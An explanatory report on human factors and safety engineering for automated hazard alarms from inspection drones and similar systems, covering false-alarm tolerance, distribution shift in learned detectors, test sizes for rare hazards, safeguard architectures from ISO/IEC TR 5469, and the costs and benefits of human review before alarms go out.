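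Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with a partly different set of 12 studies, measuring the size of each effect instead of whether it was significant. Their line crossed zero at 65% reliability, close to the earlier 70%, but the interval was wide, from 39 to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies showed any harm, and both came from the group that ran the drone experiments. Without those two, there would be no crossing point to estimate. A later experiment, Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability helped people detect signals, which fits the 70% figure but doesn't show exactly where the threshold is.

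A bigger problem for drones is that reliability counts every correct silence as a success. In the pipeline example, the software classified 9,800 of the 10,000 segments correctly, so it was 98% reliable even though more than 95% of its alarms were false. Software that never raised an alarm would have been 99.9% reliable. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with software that warns controllers of aircraft conflicts. The software met their 65% threshold when they counted all the correct silences and fell short when they counted none.

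Researchers found no statistically reliable link between precision (the share of alerts that are true) and how much an alert helped, although precision would seem a better measure. In one visual search study, fewer than a quarter of the alerts were true, and people still did far better with them than without. Those people had no other task, so checking a false alert did them little harm. The same alert might well harm the work of an operator with four drones and a radio to answer. A company would learn more from testing its own operators with and without the system, with a realistic workload and hazards as rare as in real operations, than from comparing a reliability figure with 70%.

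### Air traffic controllers who didn't ignore the alarm

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond to alarms slowly or not at all after many false ones. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in real air traffic control work. They examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true one and no slower to respond, and their aircraft were no more likely to lose the required separation.

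Many controllers had acted before the alert sounded, because they were already watching the traffic and often knew about the problem. This may explain why false alerts did so little harm, but it also makes the result less reassuring for drone operators. A lifeguard watching live video of the sea is in a similar position to a controller and can often spot a shark before the software does. But an engineer waiting for a report from a submerged drone can't see a problem developing, and has little to rely on except the report and her experience of earlier ones.

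Other studies of air traffic control show that controllers leave many alerts unanswered, though not necessarily because they distrust them. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most alerts received no response, but many alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports were nuisance alerts. Doing nothing may be the correct response if a conflict has already resolved itself.

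The 2009 study also can't show what happens when almost every alert is false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes a system in West African airspace where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false. One cause was a misalignment in how the system combined position data from different sensors. Controllers who responded well when half the alerts were true might not respond well to such a system, and a drone searching for rare damage could easily have a precision closer to that system's than to 50%.

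### How many alarms can one person handle?

Chemical plants and refineries have long had to limit the number of alarms each operator receives. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide, sets the same limits as the Norwegian offshore guide for alarm rates that are very likely to be acceptable or unacceptable, and describes an average of one alarm every five minutes as manageable. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 similarly set about 6 alarms an hour as acceptable and 12 as the most an operator can manage. They count more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood.

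These limits apply to each operator, so adding drones reduces the number of alarms each drone can send. Suppose one operator supervises four drones that each take a picture every second, together producing 14,400 an hour. To stay within 6 alarms an hour, the software can raise an alarm for only one picture in 2,400. If it wrongly flagged 2% of pictures, as in the earlier pipeline example, it would raise 288 false alarms an hour. Combining ten pictures of the same patch into one alarm would still leave about 29, more than twice the manageable maximum.

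An average alarm rate can also hide short bursts of alarms. If all four drones entered murky water together and each sent three alarms within ten minutes, the operator would face a flood of 12 alarms, even on an otherwise quiet day. The plant limits also assume a certain amount of work per alarm. If the operator had to send a drone back for another picture and wait ten minutes for the result, 6 alarms an hour would take up all her time.

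Meeting the limit doesn't make the alarms believable. The West African system produced 315 alerts in 11 months, about one a day, and nearly all were false.

Fatigue could affect operators even when alarms are rare. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 people supervise several simulated drones and found that participants depended less on the automation for one task as time went on. The researchers conclude that falling vigilance may be a problem on surveillance missions with several drones.

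### The best threshold changes when a person decides

Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that engineers can't choose the best alarm threshold without considering the person who will judge the alarms. As Wickens and Colcombe summarise the result, a person and an alarm together may outperform the person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low. Each false alarm uses some of the person's limited attention.

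Suppose an engineer has 100 minutes to review the alarms from 10,000 pipeline segments, 10 of which are damaged. The numbers for the higher threshold and the engineer are invented.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged segments flagged | 9.5 | 8 |
| Sound segments flagged | 200 | 20 |
| Time to review each alarm | 29 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| Share of real damage the engineer recognises | 70% | 95% |
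| Damaged segments confirmed | 6.7 | 7.6 |

If misses are much worse than false alarms, the lower threshold is better for software working alone. The higher threshold is better with this engineer because it leaves her time to check each alarm properly. But if she had unlimited time and recognised 95% of the damage at either threshold, she would confirm 9 damaged segments with the lower one. More false alarms can be justified for a reviewer with enough time than for the software alone, but usually fewer for a busy reviewer.

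Engineers therefore need to measure how well the reviewer performs at the alarm rate they plan to use. They would learn little about how she handles 209 pictures by testing her on ten carefully chosen ones.

### Would graded alarms help?

A drone could send "possible crack" for weak evidence and "probable crack" for strong evidence, so that an engineer could respond to probable cracks first. Experiments offer only modest support for this approach, though it seems sensible.

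Wickens and Colcombe compared a two-state alert with one that had a middle level for uncertain cases and found that the middle level had no overall benefit. In their first experiment, it made responses faster when the tracking task was easy and slower when it was hard. They cite a 1988 study by Sorkin and colleagues in which graded alerts helped with the alerted task when the other task was hard, so the effect of workload is unclear.

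The alert levels in the first experiment may have been too similar to help. In the graded version, 81% of high-level alerts were true, barely more than the 78% for ordinary alerts in the two-state version. About half of the middle-level alerts were true. A drone's alert levels might differ more. In the earlier pipeline example, a segment flagged once had a 4.5% chance of damage, and one flagged on two independent looks had a 69% chance. If those probabilities were accurate, an engineer who knew them could use her time much better.

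People can also learn from experience how far to trust an alarm. In Schuler's experiments, participants found out after each trial how the automation had done. Those who were also told how likely it was to be right adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who weren't. This information could be more useful on a pipeline, where feedback is slow, but this is a guess.

### Explanations and misplaced trust

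*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) tested how explanations affect people who supervise several search drones. Seventy-eight online workers and seven people with drone experience watched 90-second videos of simulated missions. The screen had a map, video from each drone, and messages explaining why a drone had changed its behaviour, for instance because it had detected mist or a person. Some of the detections were wrong.

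When two drones reported events at almost the same time, 64% of the online workers understood both events if the explanations were short, compared with 48% if they were detailed. Participants complained that things happened too fast. Each online worker watched only one of the five videos, so the difference is only a few people, but it is plausible that short explanations help, because a paragraph about a drone's new speed and altitude takes time to read and doesn't help anyone judge whether a person is really there.

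The same study found signs of automation bias. In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experienced participants accepted the mistake, although the drone's video was on the screen. Online workers answered 23% of questions about that situation correctly, compared with 62.5% when a drone had correctly detected mist.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations made automation bias worse. The experiment can't establish that, because every video included some explanation. The two videos also showed different events, and several people said they had trouble recognising objects in the one with the false detection. They may have accepted the drone's answer because they couldn't tell from the picture whether it was right. An engineer looking at a murky image of a pipe would often have the same problem.

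More recent work has also found that operators want to know the reasons for a system's advice. Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues (2025), in *Assisting Anomaly Detection in Maritime Shore-Based Operator Work*, developed a system that suggests how to prevent ships from colliding or running aground. Four operators who monitor ship traffic from shore tried it and thought its suggestions were meaningful and could give them more time to act. But they worried about who would be responsible and whether they could understand the basis for its assessments. These are four people's opinions of a prototype, so they don't show whether explanations would improve decisions.

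A short alarm with the evidence attached, such as a small image of the dark patch, would partly satisfy both groups. The engineer could check the finding before reading the software's reasons, which might make her less likely to accept a confidently worded mistake.

Software can also check for signs that someone trusts it too much or too little. In a drone simulation, Okamura and Yamada tested a method that infers misplaced trust from people's choices, such as leaving a task to the automation when they would do better themselves, and then displays a cue to reconsider. In the field, it is hard to tell when the person would do better. If the water turns murky but the software's estimate of its own accuracy stays high, it won't display the cue when the engineer needs it.

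## How can a learned warning system fail, and which safeguards catch the failure?

A learned warning system can fail because the drone is working in water unlike that in its training pictures, or because a sensor has broken without anyone noticing. In many such failures the drone sends no warning, so an engineer on shore can't tell a missed crack from an intact pipe. Several safeguards can catch some of these failures, but there is little evidence for most of them, and none makes up for testing on too few real hazards.

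### When the water changes

Training adjusts a network until it makes few errors on the training examples. It does not limit errors on other kinds of data, so the network can become much less accurate when its inputs differ from those examples (distribution shift).

Japnanto, Saoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale bioacoustic detection using semantic segmentation*, trained a network to find fin whale calls in recordings from an underwater microphone near São Jorge in the Azores. Analysts had marked nearly 40,000 calls in those recordings. The group then ran the network, without retraining it, on recordings from seismometers spread over a much larger area of seabed. A different analyst marked the calls at 16 of the new stations so the group could check the results.

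| | Training station | New stations |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were real calls) | 94% | 97% |
| Recall (share of real calls detected) | 80% | 33%, ranging from 9 to 53% |

The system missed two calls in three at the new stations, but an analyst who checked only its detections would have concluded that it worked slightly better there. Missed alarms are the hardest failure to discover because nobody looks at what the software discarded.

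Counting the detections wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The detector found about 52 calls an hour at the training station and fewer than 4 at one of the new ones, but fewer whales, a different season or more missed calls could each explain the difference. If the 33% figure holds for the whole seismometer network, the detector missed about 10 million calls there. Most of the missed calls were faint, and the loss may be tolerable in a study of when whales sing, but it would matter more if each call were a warning.

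The place, the type of sensor and the analyst all changed at once, so the figures can't show how much each change contributed. Precision may have held up because the training set included background noise from two of the new stations, which gave the network examples of what to ignore there. The training set had no calls from those stations.

Other detectors have also done worse on unfamiliar data. The one in *Efficient Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Killer Whales* averaged an F1 of 0.960 across three kinds of sound on its benchmark, but only 0.405 for killer whales in Puget Sound before the researchers adapted it to local recordings. In *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection* (2026), most networks had an F1 above 92% on test pictures from the collection they were trained on, but the best F1 on a second collection was 86.4%.

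The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, calls such a change in the inputs "data drift". It distinguishes this from "concept drift", where the correct answer for a given input changes. For instance, if a company raised the pressure in its pipeline, a dent that used to be tolerable could become dangerous. The pictures would look the same, so monitoring them would not reveal the change.

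### Learning the background instead of the hazard

A network can use anything that separates its labelled examples. If most pictures of damage came from one drone with a yellowish lamp, the network could learn to associate yellow light with damage. It would then do well on test pictures from the same drone but miss cracks filmed under a white lamp.

A network trained on the killer whale benchmark could learn a shortcut of this kind. Two thirds of the benchmark's examples of non-biological sound came from a separate monitoring project in Cook Inlet, Alaska. The researchers considered the noise there broadly representative, but a network could still learn to recognise Cook Inlet rather than the absence of whales. They kept each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set, but they didn't separate the data by place, so this shortcut would have raised the benchmark score. Nobody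 has shown that it caused the poor result in Puget Sound, which ordinary differences in noise could also explain.

*When Big Data Becomes a Curse* (2026) looked for traces of location in underwater recordings. A program used a set of sound measurements to identify the right station about 16% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance, even though the test recordings came from a different season than the training ones. Location therefore leaves a weak trace, but the paper notes that this doesn't prove that any detector relies on it.

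Engineers can check whether a model relies on background cues by keeping all data from some sites out of training, then testing the model on those sites. They can also paste the same crack onto different backgrounds and check whether the score changes.

### Confident mistakes

A classifier usually turns its raw outputs into scores by raising e to the power of each output and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Raw outputs of 2 for growth, 1 for shadow and 0 for crack give growth a score of 0.67 and crack a score of 0.09. If a brighter lamp doubled all the raw outputs, growth would rise to 0.87 and crack would fall to 0.02, although the picture contains no new evidence about the pipe. With an alarm threshold of 0.05 for cracks, the drone would raise an alarm before the change but not after it.

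TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently by giving wrong answers with high confidence. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a number that engineers choose on labelled data so that the scores match observed error rates. The killer whale system uses it when deciding whether to abstain. The divisor is only known to suit the labelled data, so the scores could become overconfident again in new waters.

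### Broken sensors and deliberate deception

A methane sensor stuck at 2.0 parts per million gives readings that look normal. The CUSUM detector in the earlier example adds up evidence of a leak over time, and each reading of 2.0 pushes the total back to zero, so the drone would never raise an alarm. The only sign of the fault is that the readings don't vary. A working sensor with a standard deviation of 0.5 would almost never give ten identical readings in a row, so software can flag such a run. A sensor whose readings still fluctuate but which has slowly lost sensitivity would be harder to catch.

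Such faults are common enough to matter at sea. Japnanto's group recovered 49 instruments from the larger seabed network and excluded nine because of hardware malfunctions, failed recordings or sampling rates that were too low. A detector running on a dead channel would have reported no whales. The drone monitor described earlier caught nearly all simulated sensor faults, but engineers designed those faults, and real ones may be less obvious.

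People may also deceive a sensor on purpose. In 2012, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin made a small drone helicopter descend by sending it false satellite-navigation signals. TR 5469 cites research in which stickers on an object changed what a network recognised. An attacker could use such methods to hide something, or to cause false alarms until operators stop responding. Inputs that fool one network often fool others too, so adding a second network that analyses the same image is weak protection. Adding a different kind of sensor is better, because the attacker would have to deceive both sensors consistently.

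### How many real hazards does a test need?

If a system's true miss rate is m, the probability that it catches n independent hazards in a row is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded to the nearest whole number. A system that misses nothing in 30 cases could still have a miss rate of nearly 10%, and a company needs about 300 cases without a miss to claim a rate below 1%. With one miss, the company needs 473 cases to support the same claim, and with three misses it needs 773.

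If one pipeline segment in 1,000 is damaged, as in the earlier example, a drone would have to inspect about 300,000 segments to encounter 300 damaged ones. Taking 30 pictures of each of ten cracks is no substitute. If the correlation between results for the same crack is 0.5, those 300 pictures carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and catching the crack in every picture would show only that the miss rate is below about 14%. If the system either always catches or always misses a given crack, the 300 pictures carry only as much information as ten independent ones.

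TR 5469 also recommends calculating the size of a test from the target failure rate and the desired confidence. This assumes the test data are similar enough to the data the system receives in use. No number of extra test calls from São Jorge would have revealed the 33% recall at the other stations.

Engineers can stage hazards for a test, as researchers did when they put model sharks in the sea, or generate them on a computer. Computer-generated examples may not help a detector much. In *Impact of Dataset Composition on Embedded Real-Time UAV Wildfire Detection*, De los Santos, Kelbouscas and Grando (2026) trained small fire detectors on real pictures alone and on mixtures of real and AI-generated ones. Training on unaltered real pictures gave the best overall result. Spahić's artificial pipeline damage, described earlier, may have the same weakness.

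Simulation can work, however. *A Simulation-Grounded Agentic VLM Framework for Wildfire Monitoring and Reporting* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 96% on a set of real drone footage, compared with 86% for the best alternative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on footage with and without fire, so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 7.5%. The miss rate alone could be anywhere from near zero to nearly 7.5%.

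### Matching safeguards to failures

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it doesn't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution monitor | Unfamiliar water, terrain or lighting | A crack missed in a familiar-looking picture |
| Simpler detector in parallel | Errors peculiar to the learned detector | Conditions that defeat both detectors |
| Regular "still working" signal | Crashed software or a dead link | Software that runs normally but misses hazards |
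| Random audit of silent periods | Misses that are visible in stored data | Damage that no sensor recorded |
| Trial alongside existing inspection | False alarms and frequent misses | Rare misses, and changes after the trial |
| Safe default when the link is lost | Silence caused by the lost link | Wrong silence while the link works |

#### Auditing the silence

In an audit, a person examines a random sample of what the software did not flag. This works well when the hazard is common. For example, the review of stored glider audio described earlier found missed whale calls that the alarms could not have revealed.

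A small audit can be falsely reassuring when damage is rare. In the earlier pipeline example, the software flagged 209 of 10,000 segments, and on average 9.5 of the flagged segments were damaged. Suppose an engineer checks a random 300 of the unflagged segments and finds no damage. Up to 1% of the unflagged segments, or nearly 100, could still be damaged, so the software could be missing as many as 91% of the damaged segments. To rule out a miss rate above 50%, she would have to check about 2,600 unflagged segments.

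At two seconds a picture, a reviewer could audit the stored pictures of all 2,600 segments in less than an hour and a half. But she might miss cracks, especially hairline ones, and growth may hide others. Sending a vehicle back to every segment would amount to another survey.

She could learn more from the same effort by checking a larger share of the segments where misses are likely, such as murky stretches or segments that scored just below the alarm threshold. If she checks one in ten segments of one kind, each damaged one she finds counts as ten in the estimate. Some of the sample should still come from clear pictures with low scores, because any damage the system missed with high confidence would be among them.

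#### A second detector

A simpler detector, such as the gas-balance check described earlier, can run in parallel and raise an alarm by itself. If the learned detector misses 10% of hazards and the simpler one misses 40%, the pair misses only 4%, provided their errors are independent. If their errors overlap so much that the simpler detector catches only a tenth of the hazards the learned one misses, the pair misses 9%, and the operator gets the false alarms from both.

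The leak in the ship thruster study described earlier is slight evidence that learned and rule-based detectors fail differently, although in that case the learned detector caught the rule-based alarm's mistake, not the other way around.

Two detectors can also help estimate how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one finds 80 confirmed hazards and the other 60, with 48 in common. The first has found 80% of the second's hazards, so if their errors are independent it has probably found 80% of all hazards, which makes about 100 in total. Together they have found 92, leaving about 8 that both missed. But if murky water hid another 50 hazards from both, the counts would be the same and the estimate would still be 100.

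Detectors can also share errors through their training data. The killer whale researchers collected background noise by running an existing whale detector on unlabelled sound and keeping the clips with low scores. If the older detector missed a whale call in one of those clips, the new network was trained to treat that call as background.

#### Monitoring the inputs

An out-of-distribution monitor compares each new picture or recording with the training data, for instance by the embedding distances described earlier. When the difference is too large, the drone should report that it can't inspect that stretch reliably, which is a different message from "possible crack". TR 5469 cautions that when there are many measurements, limits on each one are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, because an unusual combination can stay within every limit.

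The whale studies suggest why such monitors may miss a harmful shift. In *When Big Data Becomes a Curse*, the sound measurements identified a station only weakly, so a monitor that relied on them might not detect that a detector had moved to a new station. Most of the calls that Japnanto's detector missed were faint, so the recordings around them may have resembled ordinary background noise. Monitors can also flag changed inputs when the detector still works, and operators might learn to ignore a monitor that does so often.

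#### Signs of life and lost links

If a drone sends a short message at fixed intervals, people can notice when the messages stop. Suppose it sends one every ten minutes and an acoustic link loses one in ten at random. If operators treated every missing message as a failure, they would get about 14 false alarms a day. If they waited for three missing messages in a row, they would get about one a week but take half an hour to notice a real failure. Lost messages tend to cluster, for example when a drone passes behind a ridge, so the three-message rule would probably produce false alarms more often than that.

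A "still working" message shows only that the computer and the link work. It would be more useful if it also reported the number of pictures processed, a measure of visibility, and the result of running the detector on a stored picture of a known crack. That test can't show that the detector would recognise a crack in the current water conditions.

Operators must also decide what happens when the messages stop. TR 5469 lists switching off the power as an example of a failsafe action, which suits a machine that is dangerous only when it moves. When a warning system switches off, people may assume that the lack of warnings means there is no danger. A better default is to tell operators that the area is not being monitored and return to the previous inspection method. Canada's bad-weather speed limit to protect right whales, described earlier, works in a similar way.

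#### Running alongside the old inspection

During a trial, inspectors work as usual while the drone's software records the alarms it would have raised. The inspectors shouldn't see those alarms until they have finished, because automation bias could lead them to agree with the software.

Such a trial takes longer to measure the miss rate than the false-alarm rate. If the drone covers 10,000 segments and catches all ten damaged ones, the company will know the false-alarm rate quite precisely, but the miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

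A trial can also supply local training data. In Puget Sound, people labelled recordings that the software had selected as informative, and the F1 for killer whales rose from 0.405 to 0.755 after retraining. The new score is still far below the benchmark score, and it covers only the periods that people verified, so the detector may have missed calls at other times.

### The supervised architecture in ISO/IEC TR 5469

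TR 5469 treats a learned component as something that will sometimes be wrong and asks what engineers should build around it. It describes three arrangements, which they can combine:

- A monitor checks the component's inputs, outputs or internal state. If it finds something abnormal, a simpler function that doesn't use AI takes over. On a pipeline drone, that function could store every picture and mark the stretch for human inspection.
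- A supervisor keeps the component's output within safe limits. For example, the network might be free to add alarms but unable to cancel one when the gas balance shows a leak. If the limits are too tight, the output merely follows them and the network adds nothing.
- Several learned components vote. Three detectors that each miss 10% of hazards would miss only 2.8% by majority vote if their errors were independent. Three networks trained on the same pictures could miss close to 10%, so TR 5469 recommends using different teams, training data and sensors.

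The monitor can itself be a learned model, but its designers then have to show that it is sufficiently independent of the component it monitors.

TR 5469 also grades uses of AI by how much safety depends on them. A drone that only adds warnings to an already adequate inspection programme would probably belong at usage level C, where a failure of the AI isn't critical. If the company then cancelled those inspections and relied on the drone's automatic warnings, the same software would probably move to level A1, where AI makes decisions within a safety function. The company might have no new evidence about the software, but it would need much more for the second use.

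TR 5469 states that, when it was published, no suitable set of methods was known for the most opaque AI technology, except where the AI can't affect safety at all. The report is guidance based on a literature review and doesn't measure how well its arrangements work. A newer series on the same subject is in development, but ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

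### Safety indicators for underwater drones

An operator can also track figures that show when a whole operation is becoming less safe. In *Safety performance monitoring of autonomous marine systems*, Thieme and Utne developed 16 such indicators for a REMUS 100, a small underwater drone at NTNU. Outcome indicators count failures, such as losing contact for more than 30 minutes. Early-warning indicators measure whether protections still work, for example the share of expected status messages that arrive. Others cover preparation, such as the share of missions whose risks the team discussed beforehand.

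One outcome indicator counts the times water entered the drone without the leak sensor detecting it. People can discover these missed alarms because they clean and inspect the drone after a mission. A pipeline has no equivalent inspection unless the company pays for someone to look again.

For the early-warning indicator on critical sensors, Thieme and Utne rate performance as high if the sensors work without fault at least 99.5% of the time, and critical at 97.5% or less. They tested some of the indicators on logs from nine missions in 2015. No critical sensor failed, so they learned nothing from this indicator and suggest reconsidering whether it is useful. With only nine missions tested, such failures could still occur on up to 28% of missions. The drone touched the seabed during three missions, which may indicate poor planning. One mission ended early because of a thruster fault, but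 the records didn't include the cause of the fault.

Thieme and Utne acknowledge that they inferred the link between the indicators and safety without demonstrating it. The main hazard they considered was losing the drone, so an inspection company would need further indicators for its warnings, such as the share of pictures too murky to use, the number of misses found in audits, and how often the software detects planted damage.

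### SeaGuard

*Towards real-time safety monitoring for autonomous inland waterway vessels* (Louzis, Koimtzoglou and colleagues, 2025) proposes SeaGuard, a more automatic form of monitoring designed for a planned battery-powered container vessel that would sail European inland waterways without a crew at least part of the time. SeaGuard would detect anomalies in the vessel's own systems, work out whether a fault or a cyber-attack had caused them, estimate the risk, and suggest a response to the operators.

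The system would look for faults with a method modelled on the immune system. In the usual version, called negative selection, a program generates many random patterns and discards those that match normal operation. A new reading that matches one of the remaining patterns counts as an anomaly. The method needs only examples of normal operation, so it suits a new kind of vessel with no history of accidents. But it would miss a stuck sensor whose readings fall within the normal range, because they would match none of the remaining patterns.

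A separate network would scan the vessel's data traffic for attacks. SeaGuard would use a model of how the vessel's systems depend on one another to estimate what the vessel could no longer do, and a probabilistic model to estimate the likely consequences. It would then choose from a list of prepared responses, such as limiting traffic at the firewall when outside messages overload the network.

SeaGuard addresses broken sensors and deliberate interference, two of the failures that a detector can't easily recognise from its own data. It wouldn't reveal that the software had ignored a crack filmed by a working camera. The 2025 paper describes a design, and its developers had yet to build the algorithms and test them in simulation. They plan to train the attack detector on two collections of simulated network traffic, KDD Cup 99 and a refined version of it. The original dates from 1999, and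 traffic on a modern vessel will look quite different, so the attack detector could itself suffer from distribution shift.

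## When should a person check an alarm before it goes out?

A person should check an alarm before it goes out if waiting does little harm and the reviewer very rarely rejects a true alarm. An alarm about slow corrosion on a pipeline can meet both conditions, but one about a spreading fire usually can't. The recipient also matters, because a false evacuation order can make a whole town leave, while a false message to an engineer wastes a few minutes of her time.

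### Three arrangements

A person approves each alarm from the whale gliders described earlier before it goes out. The best argument for this arrangement is that people have information the software lacks. An engineer may remember that a contractor fitted a clamp last month where the drone now reports a crack. Baydemir also favours human approval for wildfire systems.

Approval takes time, and the reviewer may not keep up. In an early design exercise by Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, students watched recordings of simulated missions with several drones, and 83% couldn't understand or check every event when several happened at once. The students weren't approving alarms, but a reviewer who can't follow events can't properly judge alarms about them.

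Human approval also can't catch problems the drone failed to detect, and it can add to the misses when a reviewer rejects a true alarm. In the earlier pipeline example, a reviewer who wrongly rejected 2% of the true alarms would raise the average number of missed segments from 0.5 to about 0.7.

A drone can warn its operators directly while a person supervises. Spahic and colleagues expect drones to work this way, as plant alarms already do. Operators are trained to check the alarms they receive, so requiring approval first may only duplicate that check. The main objection is that frequent false alarms take up operators' time and make them less likely to respond to alarms. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang add that people who supervise such systems can lose track of the situation and shift moral responsibility to the machine.

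A drone can also warn the public or trigger a response by itself, as Dryad Networks plans for fires and as some collision-avoidance software already does. The case for this is strongest when a response that comes a minute late is useless. But the public usually can't check the evidence. A driver told to evacuate, for example, can't look at the thermal image behind the order. Some responses, such as releasing 100 litres of suppressant, also can't be undone.

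### When does review pay?

Suppose the software has flagged a pipeline segment, and the company can either send the alarm at once or have someone review it first. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true. The reviewer removes a share r of the false alarms, but also a share m of the true ones. As before, C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed one. D is the harm done by delaying a true alarm, and k is the cost of the review.

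Sending the alarm at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. With review, the false alarms that still get through cost (1 − p) × (1 − r) × C_FA. True alarms that the reviewer rejects add p × m × C_M, true alarms that she passes on late add p × (1 − m) × D, and the review itself adds k. Review is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × r × C_FA > p × [m × C_M + (1 − m) × D] + k

The left side is the saving from stopping false alarms before they go out. With invented values of p = 0.045, r = 0.9, m = 0.02, C_FA = 1 and C_M = 500, it is about 0.86. The right side depends on how fast the hazard develops.

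| Hazard | Cost of delay (D) | Harm from rejected and delayed alarms | Review pays if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow corrosion | 0 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Slow leak | 5 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Spreading fire | 50 | 2.66 | never |

If a false alarm about corrosion sends out a vessel at a cost of $50,000, review is worthwhile if it costs less than about $20,000 per alarm. An engineer's time would cost a tiny fraction of that. But if a false alarm only makes somebody look at a picture, a reviewer who looks at it first does as much work as the false alarm would cause, so k is 1 and approval can't be worthwhile. With these values, even free review stops being worthwhile once the delay does more than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

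The result depends heavily on the reviewer's mistakes. Even when review is free and causes no delay, it does more harm than good if the reviewer wrongly rejects more than about 3.8% of true alarms. The engineer in the earlier example recognised 95% of real damage when she had enough time, so she would wrongly reject about 5% and exceed that limit.

The limit is so strict because, at these costs, sending an alarm is better on average than rejecting it if the chance that it is real exceeds about 0.2%. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of true alarms, about 0.1% of the alarms she rejects are real, so rejecting them is right on average. If she wrongly rejects 5% of true alarms, about 0.26% of the alarms she rejects are real, and the company would do better to send every alarm.

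Approval is even less useful when the evidence is strong. A segment flagged on two independent looks had a 69% chance of damage. Even if review were instant and free, it would be worthwhile for such alarms only if the reviewer rejected fewer than about one in 1,200 true alarms. A sensible company might therefore send its strongest alarms directly and have a person review the weaker ones.

Training can reduce the reviewer's errors. In *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation*, Thieme and Utne modelled how well people and an underwater drone perform together, using NTNU's robotics laboratory as a case study. In the model, performance improved most when operators had more experience and better training, and when the vehicle had more reliable autonomous functions and better awareness of its situation. There was too little data on operators and underwater drones to test the model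 thoroughly, so this ranking is an informed estimate. It also concerns whole missions, and reviewing alarms may depend on different skills.

#### The same fire, two recipients

The fire alarm in the table should go straight to the fire crew. If the same alarm would start an evacuation, a false one might do 20 times as much harm. The harm prevented by review would then rise from 0.86 to about 17, while the harm from rejected and delayed alarms would stay at 2.66 if the other values don't change. Review is then worthwhile unless it costs more than about 14.5.

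The drone could therefore alert the crew immediately while a duty officer looks at the picture and decides whether to evacuate. The other values might change too, because people can die if an evacuation is delayed. But a false alarm here does so much harm that a review with no other drawback would be worthwhile unless the delay did about 380 units of harm, roughly three quarters of the harm of a missed fire.

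### Sending first and checking afterwards

A company can also let the drone send the alarm immediately, marked "not yet reviewed", and have a person check it afterwards and withdraw it if it is false. True alarms arrive on time, so D no longer counts. Withdrawing a false alarm prevents less harm than stopping it before it goes out, because some of the harm happens before the withdrawal.

If a quarter of that harm has already happened when the reviewer withdraws a false fire alarm, perhaps because the crew has started driving, the harm avoided falls from 0.86 to about 0.64. The reviewer still wrongly withdraws 2% of true alarms, which adds 0.45 of harm as before, so the check is worthwhile if its own burden is less than about 0.19. A check before the alarm was never worthwhile for the same fire.

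Sending an alarm first and withdrawing it if it is false works only if people can reverse the response. A truck can turn round, and a ship that has slowed down can speed up again, but withdrawing the alarm doesn't help once a drone has dropped its fire suppressant.

Someone also has to prepare in advance to withdraw a false alarm, because having a person send alarms does not always prevent false ones. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the public a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones.

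If a company wants a person to approve alarms first, it can limit the delay with a deadline. The drone requests approval and sends the alarm anyway if nobody answers within, say, five minutes. A reviewer who is asleep or has lost her connection would then delay a true alarm by at most five minutes instead of blocking it. The company would need to count how often the deadline passes without an answer, because if reviewers rarely answer in time, most alarms go out unchecked.

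### A precedent from nuclear early warning

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the report false and told his superiors. He was right, and the system had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation could give leaders more time to decide in a crisis, but that people might also rely on the system instead of their own judgement. They considered machine learning too immature to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control. Petrov's case supports having a person check an alarm before anyone responds, but pipeline alarms differ in two ways. A false missile alarm could have helped start a nuclear war, so it might have been as harmful as a missed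 attack, whereas a false alarm about a crack wastes a vessel's trip. Petrov also had other reasons for doubt, since he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launch, while an engineer often has only one murky picture to go on.

### What the EU AI Act means by oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it during use can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and circumstances of use.

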